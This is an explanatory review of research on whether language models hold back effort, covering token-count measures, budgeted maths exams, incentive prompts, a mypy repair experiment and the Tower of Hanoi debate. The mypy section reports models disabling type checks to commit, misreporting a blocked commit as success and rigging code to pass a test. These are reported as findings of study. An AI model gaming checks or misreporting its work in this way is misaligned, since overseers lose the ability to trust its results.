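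Whether a higher effort setting multiplies the best length by the same factor on every task depends on how training penalizes tokens. The best length is t* = d × ln(v / (λd)), where d is the task's difficulty and λ is the penalty per token. If λ is the same for all tasks and a higher setting halves it, the best length rises by 30 percent on a task with d = 1,000 but more than quadruples on a task with d = 8,000. If λ is instead inversely proportional to difficulty, as with λ = 0.1/d, halving it raises the best length by 30 percent on every task.

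Sun and colleagues showed that a higher setting increases compute use on easy tasks, which is strong evidence against a ceiling in the models they tested. They did not show that the multiplier is fixed, because their comparison leaves out hard tasks, where the ratio would have to be the same. The ratio for GPT-5.6-sol already differs between terminal tasks and software repairs. They also ran each agent task only once per setting, so luck partly determined which tasks counted as always solved. Running GPT-OSS on the software repairs and GPT-5.6 on the arithmetic would cost little and show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tasks.

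### What a token count leaves out

All of these studies measure effort by tokens or their price, but a higher count can also mean that a model is stuck. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026), one model hit the token limit on 85.9 percent of a set of logic puzzles. On another test, several models' cut-off answers ended in heavily repeated text. A tester who looked only at length would conclude that the models put the most effort into these runs.

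A count of reasoning tokens can also miss work. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-luna, another model that Sun and colleagues tested, wrote no reasoning tokens but made an average of 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort. Its bill was 4.6 times as high, even though it solved these tasks at every setting. The work had moved from the reasoning into the steps the agent took.

Where a provider hides the reasoning, outsiders have only its reported length, which can be coarse. Davidson received counts for OpenAI's o3 in blocks of 64 tokens, and the model averaged about 304 tokens per decision, so one block was about a fifth of the average. Even when the reasoning is visible, the computation that produces the answer may happen elsewhere. Hu, in an earlier comment on the response-time research, warned that the text might be partly a performance that sets up the answer without faithfully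 showing how the model reached it.

Models also differ in how wordy they are. Kaiser and colleagues separate wordiness from workload by using puzzles whose workload they can count. In their main test, a puzzle describes several people, lists a series of changes that apply under certain conditions, and asks about one person at the end. The workload, W, is the number of conditions to check plus the number of changes to that person. A model's overhead is the number of tokens it writes, T, divided by W. Average overhead ranged from 13.7 tokens per unit of work in the tersest model to 127 in the wordiest.

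A second quantity, κ (kappa), indicates whether the overhead grows or shrinks as puzzles get larger:

κ = average T / (average W × average overhead)

For example, suppose a model writes 500 tokens on a puzzle with a workload of 10 and 5,000 on one with a workload of 100. Its overhead is 50 on both, and κ is 1. If it writes only 2,500 tokens on the larger puzzle, its overhead on that puzzle falls to 25 and κ falls to 0.73. A model that writes twice as much on both puzzles has twice the overhead but the same κ. So κ can show that a model does proportionally less on larger tasks, however wordy it is.

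A κ below 1 does not prove that a model is skimping. The value could also be low because some approaches become more efficient on large problems, or because the model gives up on large problems. Kaiser and colleagues found that giving up could not be the whole explanation, because among the answers that models finished, wrong ones were on average 1.23 times as long as right ones. They also warn against comparing κ across benchmarks, since its value depends on the mix of small and large problems. The workload is the number of steps for an ideal solver, which may not match what is difficult for a particular model.

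Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, look inside the model instead. A transformer's prediction of the next token takes shape gradually as it passes through the layers. HyperLens takes the model's internal state after a given layer, sends it straight through the last few layers, and measures how much probability the model would now give its leading candidates. This is the model's confidence at that layer, C. Adding up the missing confidence over the later layers gives what Lu and colleagues call the refinement area:

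Ω = sum of (1 − C) over the later layers

If confidence over four layers runs 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, Ω is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.55. If it runs 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, Ω is 2.4, because the prediction settled later. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Ω averaged 1.78 on easy coding tasks and 3.05 on hard ones. Across eight open models and four subjects, Ω was higher on hard tasks in nearly every comparison.

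The size of those gaps is less reliable than their direction. For each model, Lu and colleagues tried sending the state through one, three or five final layers and reported the version with the largest gap between easy and hard tasks. The easy and hard tasks also came from different collections, so they may differ in style as well as difficulty.

Ω might show whether a model detects that a task is hard, even if it doesn't write any more. But it doesn't measure computation, since a token with high Ω takes as much computation as any other. It also has to be interpreted together with the length of the answer. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on problems of intermediate difficulty, its Ω per token rose on maths and code, which looks like more effort. But its answers became so short that total Ω per answer fell sharply, and its accuracy mostly fell too. Measuring Ω also requires access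 to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT-5.6.

### What difficulty can reveal about economising

All three explanations of skimping are compatible with effort that rises with difficulty. A model that never tries to save compute will write more on a thirty-step problem than on a one-step problem, because there are more steps to write down. A model trained to save compute will often do the same, since a short attempt at a long problem earns no reward. A fall in effort on the hardest tasks would be more informative, because a constant penalty per token predicts one. However, a model may also stop early because it can't solve the task.

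The extra spending on tasks that low effort already solves is more useful evidence. It counts against the idea that the model constantly weighs the benefit of more work against the compute required, since such a model should stop once the answer is secure. Choosing xhigh does in effect tell the model that saving tokens matters little, and a model can't always know that its answer is right. Still, GPT-5.6-sol spent more than four times as much on repairs it could already do at low effort, which suggests that it was responding to the requested level far more than to any need for extra work. A trained habit would explain this better than constant weighing of benefit against compute.

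Sun and colleagues also asked models to choose an effort level from a task's description before starting, and the choices were not consistently better than random. This suggests that models make much of their adjustment while working, as they run into problems, rather than in advance. It does not show that they cannot judge difficulty, because picking the lowest effort level that will succeed is harder than judging which of two tasks is more difficult.

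Testers can also easily mistake the effect of difficulty for an effect of importance, because it is so large. Putting the same slur in both posts made Gemini 2.5 Pro write 50% more. If the code for the medicine labels is even slightly more complex than the code for the canteen menus, a tester comparing the two could wrongly conclude that the model reasoned more because the labels affect patients.

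## Do models spend more on tasks that matter more?

If a model saves its effort for important work, it should use its tokens on the most valuable tasks when it has too few for everything. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August with maths exams that stated how many points each question was worth. The points made very little difference to how much the models wrote on each question.

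### One token budget for a whole exam

Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 competition maths problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The model saw all the questions at once, with their points and a total budget of reasoning tokens. Its instructions were to maximise its score, and it could take the questions in any order, skip some or come back to them later. A right answer earned full points and a wrong one nothing. After the model finished reasoning or reached the limit, it gave its answers in reply to a follow-up message, and these answers did not count against the budget.

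The team built 50 exams of each length and gave the same exams to seven models. Two were small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, three were Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, Flash and Pro. To test the effect of value, the team gave each question a random score from 1 to 15 points, so that points had no systematic link to difficulty or position. To test the effects of position and difficulty, they made every question worth 10 points and shuffled the order.

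Each exam produces one long stretch of reasoning, which the researchers divided at the question labels. Text after "Q3" counted as effort on question 3 until the next label appeared. They then computed a rank correlation within each exam, which is 1 if the questions with the most points always get the most tokens and 0 if there is no relation. Hard questions can land early in an exam by chance, so for position they used a partial correlation, which removes the influence of difficulty:

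(a − b × c) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Here a is the correlation of effort with position, b that of effort with difficulty, and c that of position with difficulty. If a is −0.40, b is 0.30 and c is −0.20, the formula gives −0.36, so the tendency for harder questions to come earlier would explain only a little of the fall in effort. Swapping a and b gives the correlation of effort with difficulty, controlling for position.

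| Correlation of effort with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Models wrote less on later questions, especially in long exams, and mostly worked through the questions in the printed order (the correlation between printed order and working order was about 0.68 at every exam length). They wrote more on harder questions, but this effect faded as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues infer that the models kept working on a hard question for as long as the budget allowed, rather than deciding in advance to write more on it.

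The correlation with points is small, but on 20-question exams it is probably not zero. By a rough calculation, chance would move one model's average over 50 such exams by about 0.03. The three Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.17 to 0.23, while DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro had −0.03 and 0.00. So some models responded weakly to value when tokens were very scarce, and the two newest did not respond. On five-question exams, chance would move a model's average by about 0.07, so a weak response could have gone unnoticed.

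### Choosing questions like items for a knapsack

Even a perfect exam-taker would not give the most tokens to the questions with the most points, because cost matters too. A 6-point question that takes 1,500 tokens is a better buy than a 12-point question that takes 6,000. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most value into a limited space. A simple strategy is to start with the questions that have the highest value density:

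density = points / tokens needed, or zero if the model can't solve the question

To estimate the tokens needed, the researchers gave each model the questions one at a time, with up to 40,960 tokens for each. They counted a model as having seriously worked on a question in the exam if it wrote at least 200 tokens on it or returned to it at least once. On ten-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, 59 percent of the questions that models seriously worked on were among the densest, the same share that random choice would give, while 76 percent were among the earliest. Almost a third of all reasoning tokens went to questions that the model had failed when given them one at a time.

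The 59 percent figure is weaker evidence than the correlations. The researchers estimated each density from a single attempt, and errors in the estimates pull the overlap towards chance. An easy question solved on the first attempt in 150 tokens would not count as seriously worked on, although it offers the most value per token in the exam. The easiest questions also came first, so a model that simply started at the top should have picked more high-density questions than expected by chance, unless the difficulty labels are a poor guide to how many tokens the model itself needs.

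As a more practical check, the researchers compared the models' own division of the budget with an equal split, in which each question got its own session and the same share of the tokens. With five questions, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when they managed the budget themselves. With 20 questions, all seven models scored lower when they did so, by 5.0 points on average. Poor budgeting may not explain the whole loss, because separate sessions also remove the distraction of the other 19 questions. But the models did leave much of the longer exams untouched. DeepSeek-V4 Flash seriously worked on an average of 4.5 questions out of 10, and 4.7 out of 20.

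### Moving the questions and the points

The researchers also tied points to difficulty, giving the most points to the hardest questions in one version and to the easiest in another. If easy questions earn the most and come first, working through the exam in order is close to ideal. When the hard, low-value questions came first instead, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro still largely followed the printed order and spent their tokens on those questions. Their scores fell by 16 and 19 percentage points on average.

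Fan and colleagues conclude that models adapt little to new orders and new prices, but their appendix suggests that this is too strong for the other five models. With the hardest questions first and equal points for all, the correlation between the printed order and the order in which these models worked averaged 0.57. When the easy questions at the end earned the most, it fell to 0.23. For the largest Qwen3 model it fell from 0.26 to −0.25, so the model tended to start near the back. Only the points had changed, so they affected where these models started. The models also scored about as well as when the easy questions came first, but this doesn't prove they planned well, because one of them did so while mostly keeping to the printed order.

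With random points, a question's value hardly affected when the models worked on it (correlations of −0.03 to −0.09, where negative means that more valuable questions came earlier). Perhaps the models can detect a steady rise in points towards the end of the page but do not pick out valuable questions scattered through a list.

Telling the models to plan their token use helped them cover more of the exam. On 20-question exams, the five smaller models seriously worked on 54 percent of the questions, up from 40 percent. But the average correlation between effort and the points a question was worth fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so they spread their tokens more evenly without favouring the questions worth more. A hint that they could skip questions raised coverage by less, and a hint to recheck early answers did not help.

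Four of the models also took exams in which they had to predict the output of short Python functions. The budget was 3,000 tokens, about enough for three questions, so in a 20-question exam the choice of questions should have mattered a lot. The models followed the printed order almost perfectly (0.99), and the correlation between effort and points averaged about 0.02.

### What points can stand in for

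The exams were a favorable test of the hypothesis because the value of each question was explicit, tokens were scarce and the prompt stated the goal. A model that calculated how to use its tokens should have responded strongly to differences in value. According to the formula for optimal effort, doubling a question's value should increase the tokens used on it even when questions don't compete for a budget.

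Splitting the text at question labels is imprecise, since a model may compare two questions in one passage or return to a question without naming it. But such errors should also have obscured the effect of position, which was still clear. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Five of the seven are small by current standards, and none comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose products prompted most of the complaints about skimped work.

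The prompt also stated the budget only once, and the models had no running count of what they had used. A model that predicts it will finish every question has little reason to start with the valuable ones. The models may have failed partly because they misjudged how many questions the budget would cover, rather than because they ignored the questions' value.

Points are also a weak proxy for importance, because no one is affected if a model loses a 15-point question. A model that ignores points might still take more care over medicine labels than canteen menus because it imitates its training text. The exam results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that models calculate what each task is worth, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they have learned to take more care with certain subjects. The results are also what we would expect from the published training recipes.

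### Can models forecast what a task will cost?

A model can't divide a budget sensibly if it has no idea how many tokens each question will take. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested this ability separately. They first recorded how many tokens a model used on each of about 30 problems, and whether it solved them. They then showed the same model the problems again, with a budget of half the recorded total, and asked for a plan that listed which problems to attempt, in what order and with how many tokens. They did not run the plan. They worked out from the recorded attempts how many problems it would have solved, and scored it as

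efficiency = (plan − random order) / (best possible − random order)

If a random order would solve 6 problems, the best plan 14 and the model's plan 8, the efficiency is 0.25.

Across 20 models, ten of which were tested both with and without extended reasoning, the average efficiency was 0.10 when the models' token allocations were only advisory. When the allocations were enforced as limits on each problem, the average fell to −0.60, far worse than a random order. In an analysis of single plans, the models allocated too few tokens to 80 percent of the problems they chose, typically about a quarter of what they had used before.

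Such large underestimates could explain why models run out of tokens halfway through an exam. They don't explain why a model ignores points, since the points are printed next to each question and the model doesn't have to predict them. *TRIAGE* can't test whether models spend more on problems worth more, because every problem in it is worth one point. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta chose this so that the points could not reveal which problems were hard.

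They did find that models can hold back effort from hopeless questions. When they mixed in questions that nobody could answer from the information given, then without extended reasoning the ten models left 26 percent of them out of their plans, and with it they left out 47 percent. These choices reflect a judgement about the chance of success, though, so the result doesn't show whether models consider how much a success would matter.

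Models can also learn to ration tokens. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict, before each problem, roughly how many tokens it would need, and to skip problems it was unlikely to solve. Each test had three maths problems that shared 512 or 1,024 tokens. In the hardest version, with the difficult problems first and 512 tokens, the original model solved an average of 0.15 problems out of three and the trained model solved 0.93. In one test, the trained model immediately skipped a long geometry problem and solved the two easy problems after it.

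Zhao and colleagues also report results with unequal points, in which the hardest problem earns three times as much as the easiest. But they applied those points after the models had written their answers, so this comparison can't show whether the models would work harder for a larger reward. The closest evidence is still the experiment by Kleinman and colleagues, in which a small model learned to write more on questions worth more points. The models in the exam study seem to have ignored value because nobody had trained them to use it, not because they couldn't learn to.

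### Self-rated motivation and effort

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, March 2026) seems at first to point the other way. The researchers asked five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 small tasks. All five models are old by now, and none is a reasoning model. The models did the tasks in separate sessions, and GPT-4o graded the results on seven scales, one of which was effort and engagement.

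The ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between the answers when the researchers asked twice. Ratings given before a task had a correlation of 0.18 with answer length and 0.31 with judged effort. For ratings given after the task, when the models could see their own answers, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.44. Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, and that it organises their choices, effort and performance.

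These correlations are modest, and the type of task could produce them even if motivation had no effect on effort. Task category accounted for 68 percent of the variation in the ratings. Models gave low ratings to repetitive jobs, such as counting from one to a billion, and the set also included tasks that need a body and requests that a model should refuse. A model can't complete such tasks however hard it tries, so a judge will mark down the results. Programming tasks tended to get high ratings, and they also suit these models. Correlations among tasks of a single type would be better evidence that the ratings are related to effort.

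The measure of effort is also doubtful. GPT-4o's effort scores correlated at 0.81 with its quality scores and 0.83 with its completion scores, so it was largely rating how good the answers were. It also graded its own answers along with those of the other four models. Answer length is a more objective measure, but the researchers capped answers at 1,000 tokens.

In the study's experiments, the researchers controlled for task type by putting each test sentence before every task and comparing the results with those from the plain version. Two of the sentences were meant to discourage the model. One called the task meaningless, and the other said it was probably too difficult and that "there is no point in trying hard". Both led to shorter answers and lower scores for effort and overall performance.

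The sentences clearly caused the decline, but a loss of motivation is only one possible explanation. Telling a model there is no point in trying hard is close to telling it not to try. Calling a task meaningless is less direct, but a user who says that about their own request may well be content with a brief reply. A low effort setting also makes a model do less, without implying that it has lost motivation.

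The encouraging sentences appealed to money, competition, purpose, guilt or the fear of punishment. All of them raised the models' ratings of their own motivation, but effort and performance rose only for some models and sentences. The main exception was a sentence that threatened the loss of money, which made answers longer in all five models. In most of the models, it also raised judged effort and performance more than the promise of a reward did.

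Promised money had a much clearer effect on which task a model chose. When the researchers offered two tasks and attached a $1,000 reward to one, the models picked that task 81 percent of the time on average. When they called one of the tasks futile, the models picked it only 12.5 percent of the time.

### Tips, threats and promised money

Users tried such sentences long before anyone studied them systematically. In December 2023, during the complaints about GPT-4, Theia Vogel asked it for a piece of code and told it to expect a $20 tip, a $200 tip or no tip. Compared with answers to the same request without any mention of a tip, the answers were about 6 percent longer when she offered $20, 11 percent longer when she offered $200 and 2 percent shorter when she said she would not tip. She averaged only a handful of answers for each version.

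Earlier that year, Li and colleagues had reported in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* that models scored better when a prompt ended with a sentence such as "This is very important to my career". But in *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found that offering models tips or threatening them had no reliable effect on overall accuracy on difficult science and engineering questions, though accuracy on individual questions rose or fell.

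*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), a working paper, is the broadest test of whether models perform better when promised money. The researchers used eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work for pay, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and copying out distorted text. They ran each task 20 times on each of 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One prompt promised $0.50 for every correct answer, and another said there was no payment. Average accuracy was 68.6 percent with the promise and 68.1 percent without it. When the prompt also told the model that it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6 percent with or without the promise.

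With 3,680 answers to each prompt, an average gain of more than about three points is unlikely. But the design left the models little room to show extra effort. Belotti and colleagues set reasoning models to high effort but limited every response to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning. Under the neutral prompt, every model got all the additions right, so offering money could not have raised those scores. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and o3 scored zero on both counting zeros and Sudoku, perhaps because they ran out of tokens, since an unfinished response counted as wrong. If so, they could not have put more effort into those tasks when offered money.

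The economists explain their result by saying that models have no choice about effort, because each request triggers a computation fixed by the model's architecture. The computation for a single token is fixed, but the number of tokens a reasoning model writes is not. The study shows that a promise of money did not make the answers more accurate, but it does not show whether the models used more compute. The economists recorded token counts to calculate costs and did not compare them between the paid and unpaid prompts.

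### Discouragement and stated value

These results conflict less than the titles suggest. The exam study measured how models divide tokens between questions, the economists measured accuracy, and the motivation study measured how long the visible answers were and how good they were judged to be. A sentence about money can make an answer longer without making it more correct, which would fit both Vogel's result on tipping and the economists' result.

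Models may seem to respond to discouragement but not to value because they already do nearly as much as they can by default, so a prompt can only lower their effort. That might be true of the short tasks in the economists' study, where models were running at high effort. But it can't explain the exam results, because a model could have used more tokens on a valuable question by using fewer on another.

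Stated value affected what models chose to do. In the motivation study, they usually picked the task with the reward, and in the exam study, five models changed the order in which they worked when the easy questions at the end earned the most. But once a model was working on a question, the question's value had little or no effect on how much the model wrote. This fits what we know of training. Developers train models to follow the wording of a request, and a stated reward is an obvious reason to pick one option when the request is to "choose one of these tasks" or "maximise your total score". How much work a model then does depends more on habits it learned in training that rewarded every correct answer equally.

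Wording also explains the effect of discouragement better than value does. "There is no point in trying hard" mentions effort directly, while the model has to infer from "this question is worth 15 points" that it should try harder. A threat of losing money also made answers longer, even though it doesn't mention effort. The model may have learned from human writing that people take more care when they have something to lose. If so, it is imitating a response to certain phrases, and the size of the stake might not matter. None of these studies tested this by varying the size of the threatened loss.

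A fairer test of importance would vary only the consequences of the work, without mentioning points, payments or effort. The exam results can't show whether models would take more care over the medicine labels in such a test, because only a score depended on the exam answers.

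## Telling a model that cannot from one that does not try

A model that does little work and then fails may have held back, or it may have had nothing useful left to try. To find out which, a tester can keep the model and task the same, change only the incentive, such as a promised reward or a new grading rule, and measure how much work the model does and how often it succeeds.

| Work | Success | Likely explanation |
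|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The model could do more than it had been doing |
| Rises | Unchanged | The model had been holding back, but something else also prevents success |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model was already doing all it usefully could, or the new reason meant nothing to it |
| Unchanged | Rises | The new wording helped in some other way, perhaps by clarifying the task |

### A surprise payment before a maths test

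Economists have used this method to test whether students who leave the last questions of a test blank are bored or don't know the answers. In 2016, Gneezy, List and colleagues gave a 25-minute test to 447 students in two American high schools and 280 in three Shanghai schools, as they report in *Measuring Success in Education* (2017). Its 25 maths questions came from PISA, an international school assessment. Just before the test, about half of the American students received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose a dollar for each question they got wrong or left blank. The Shanghai students got a similar offer in yuan. The students didn't know about the money in advance, so they couldn't study for it, and any gain had to come from effort during the test.

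The payment raised American scores by 1.4 to 1.6 questions, depending on the statistical controls. In Shanghai the gain was about a quarter of a question, small enough to be due to chance. In the second half of the test, the payment also raised the share of questions the American students attempted by about 10 percentage points. They got a larger share of their attempts right, so they were not just guessing more. Gneezy and colleagues added a fourth Shanghai school in the published 2019 version and reached the same conclusion.

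The weakest American students attempted more questions when paid, so they had been holding back. But the extra effort did little to raise their scores, possibly because they did not understand the material.

The analogy with models fails in several ways. Unlike a student, a model gains nothing from a promise of $25, and promises of money did not make models more accurate in the study by Belotti and colleagues. A tester therefore needs to give the model a reason to try that training has taught it to act on, and grading is an obvious candidate.

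When an incentive does not change performance, the result is also harder to interpret for a model than for a person. The Shanghai students kept answering to the end of the test without pay, which suggests that they were already trying. A model whose performance stays the same may already be doing as well as it can, or the incentive may not influence it at all. To rule out the second possibility, a tester has to show that the same incentive changes the model's behaviour on some other task.

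The most serious difference between offering an incentive to a student and to a model is that the model reads about it in the same text that describes the task. The model can therefore learn from a sentence about grading which part of the job the user cares about, whereas a student learns nothing about the maths from an envelope of dollar bills.

### A repository with 258 errors

An experiment from August 2026 used grading as the incentive. It tested Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a coding model from Alibaba that does not write reasoning before it acts. Working on a small Python package, the model had to write a script that runs mypy before every commit (a saved set of changes) and blocks the commit if mypy finds type errors. These are places where a program may treat one kind of value as another, such as text as a number. The model then had to commit a small file of its own, with instructions to fix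 any type errors that came up.

The package already contained 10, 51 or 258 type errors, so a script that checked for them properly would block the commit until the model had fixed them all. The experimenters ran each version 100 times, with a limit of 100 steps per run.

| Outcome in 100 runs | 10 errors | 51 errors | 258 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed honestly | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Committed by a workaround | 25 | 33 | 22 |
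| Quit without committing | 58 | 64 | 76 |
| Share of quitting runs with no edits | 2% | 78% | 93% |
| Median steps before quitting | 56 | 20 | 17 |

With 10 errors, in nearly every run where the model quit, it had edited the code first, and half of those runs lasted 56 steps or more, so they look like failures of ability. With 258 errors, the model typically ran mypy twice and stopped without repairing anything. In one such run, it took 12 steps, then reported that the blocked commit showed the script was working as intended. Workarounds, such as switching off the check, did not become clearly more common as the number of errors increased, though the experiment could only have detected a change of about 19 percentage points or more.

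The results so far show that the model gives up sooner on bigger jobs, but not whether the cause is effort or ability, because adding errors makes the task harder as well as longer. The experimenters therefore kept the 258 errors and added one of two paragraphs about grading, though no one actually awarded any points. Under one, only a commit that passed the check cleanly would earn credit. Under the other, the score would be the share of errors fixed, even if no commit went through.

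In 1 of 100 runs under all-or-nothing grading, the model began a repair that mypy could verify, compared with 41 of 100 under partial credit. With no paragraph about grading, it did so in 2 of 100, so mentioning a grade made no difference by itself. Workarounds occurred in 12 of 100 runs under each grading rule.

The model, the code and the errors were the same in both conditions, and chance would almost never produce a gap of 40 runs. So the amount of work was elastic, meaning it changed with the reason to do it. The model had been able to start repairing all along but hardly ever did.

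Yet none of the partial-credit runs finished. Eighteen of them ran out of steps in the middle of repairs, and the experimenters say that fixing all 258 errors would not fit into 100 steps, so even a very able model would have had a success rate of zero. A higher limit might have let some runs finish, but the model managed an honest commit in only 15 of 100 runs when there were just 10 errors to fix. The experiment shows that the model could have done more, but not that doing more would have completed the job.

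One run's near-perfect recorded score of 0.996, with only one error left, is probably an artefact. The remaining error was a syntax error, which normally makes mypy stop before it checks anything else, and the model's own report mentioned type errors it had not fixed. If the experimenters counted a repair as verified whenever mypy's total fell, the same artefact may have added a few runs to the 41.

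### Why partial credit might have worked

A model that weighs effort against reward would behave this way, because partial credit rewards even a repair it can't complete. This is the clearest case so far of effort changing with a stated reward.

The experimenters doubt that the model weighed its options. It saw the full list of errors but never estimated how long the repairs would take, and they suspect it reacted by reflex to a large number. The transcripts can't settle this because the model writes no reasoning. It mentioned grading in 19 of the all-or-nothing runs and 7 of the partial-credit runs, so its comments don't match the change in its behaviour.

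The partial-credit paragraph may also have made the request clearer. In some runs without it, the model wrote that the existing errors were not part of the job. The prompt did include an instruction to fix them, but a score based on the number of errors fixed makes that reading much less plausible. A useful control would replace the paragraph with a request to fix as many errors as possible, without mentioning a score. If the model still began repairs in 41 of 100 runs, clearer instructions would explain the result as well as partial credit does.

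The result comes from one model, and a reasoning model might estimate the work before deciding whether to start. The experimenters took their task from *why do models task game*, an Alignment Forum analysis in which the reasoning model DeepSeek v4 Pro faced 258 errors under a slightly different prompt. It left the errors unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, which still implies that a stronger model could often complete the job.

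Partial credit changed how much work Qwen did but not how often it used workarounds. DeepSeek v4 Pro responded differently in a separate task, where one of six tests was wrong and the model could pass it only by rigging its code. It did this more often when the score was all-or-nothing than when it would get credit for the other five tests.

### Apple's shrinking reasoning

The best-known dispute over whether models cannot solve a problem or do not try began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The paper, from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

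The models did well on small puzzles, but their success rate dropped towards zero from around eight disks. Their reasoning grew longer with the size of the puzzle until near the same point, then began to shrink, although they could use up to 64,000 tokens and mostly used far fewer. This shrinking was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have a fundamental limit, but a constant penalty per token in training should produce the same decline.

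The best-known reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as having intended it as obvious satire. It nevertheless identified real problems in Apple's tests. One was the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a complete list takes:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
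| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A 15-disk answer would need five times the available tokens, so a failure there is not evidence about a model's reasoning. Apple also used a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Apple marked the models wrong for not finding one.

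Neither problem explains the failures at eight disks, where the list would fill only 4 percent of the budget. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the token limit and proposes that models stop by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. Their answers were nearly always correct and used under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

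But asking for a program changes the task. Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may reproduce the program from its training data and still be unable to carry out its steps. Apple's results are some evidence for this, because giving models the algorithm in the prompt did not help them solve larger puzzles.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and the river puzzles with six or more pairs. They also reported that with eight disks, the first bad move typically came around move 40 of 255. Declining to write out a long list would explain missing moves, but not an illegal move so early. This is the best evidence for Apple's side, but it covers only answers in the requested format, and the filter may have removed some runs in which a model gave up.

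Compounding errors don't fully explain the collapse either. If a model solves the 31-move puzzle 95 percent of the time, it should solve the 255-move puzzle about 66 percent of the time at the same reliability per move. The models must have become less reliable on each move as the puzzle grew. That could be because larger puzzles are harder to keep track of, or because the models reasoned less carefully about them.

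### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. It wrote more tokens per request as the puzzle grew, then fewer once the puzzle was too hard. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports tests with eight disks or fewer in which no answers were cut off, so an output limit can't explain failures in that range.

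When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini work on the puzzle together, the pair struggled with four or more disks. They kept writing at length and mostly made legal moves, but moved disks back and forth without progress, so they clearly failed despite plenty of work. On the river puzzle, Gemini reliably solved versions with up to 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, and it also wrote the most on those versions. So Apple's impossible versions had made the models look much worse at this puzzle than they were, and a larger puzzle is not always harder.

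The collapse also occurs in newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found sharp drops in success on nine kinds of puzzle with models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. But their checker accepts only complete, valid solutions, so the success rates don't show whether a model stopped early or made a mistake. The limit also depends on the system the model is part of. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves.

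Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tried to count how often models give up. They ran six models on puzzles of up to 12 disks, all small enough to fit within the models' output limits. A panel of other models read the reasoning and classified a failure as giving up if the model had abandoned the puzzle, claiming it was too long or exceeded its capacity, and as inability if the model had tried and got the moves wrong.

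Giving up accounted for 73.4 percent of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1, two of the main models in Apple's paper. The share was 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lawsen was therefore right that the older models often stopped by choice. The newer Claude mostly failed while trying, although a model that gives up without saying so would be counted the same way.

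Igbinedion and colleagues think that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they will need. In runs where the model complained about length, its estimates were about 24 percent too high, while in other runs they were 19 percent too low. But the researchers asked for the estimate after the run and divided it by the number of tokens the model had written, so stopping early may itself have raised the ratio. The complaints also don't look like a habit of saving tokens, because when a model complained about length and still solved the puzzle, its answer was on average 2,300 tokens longer than a correct answer without a complaint.

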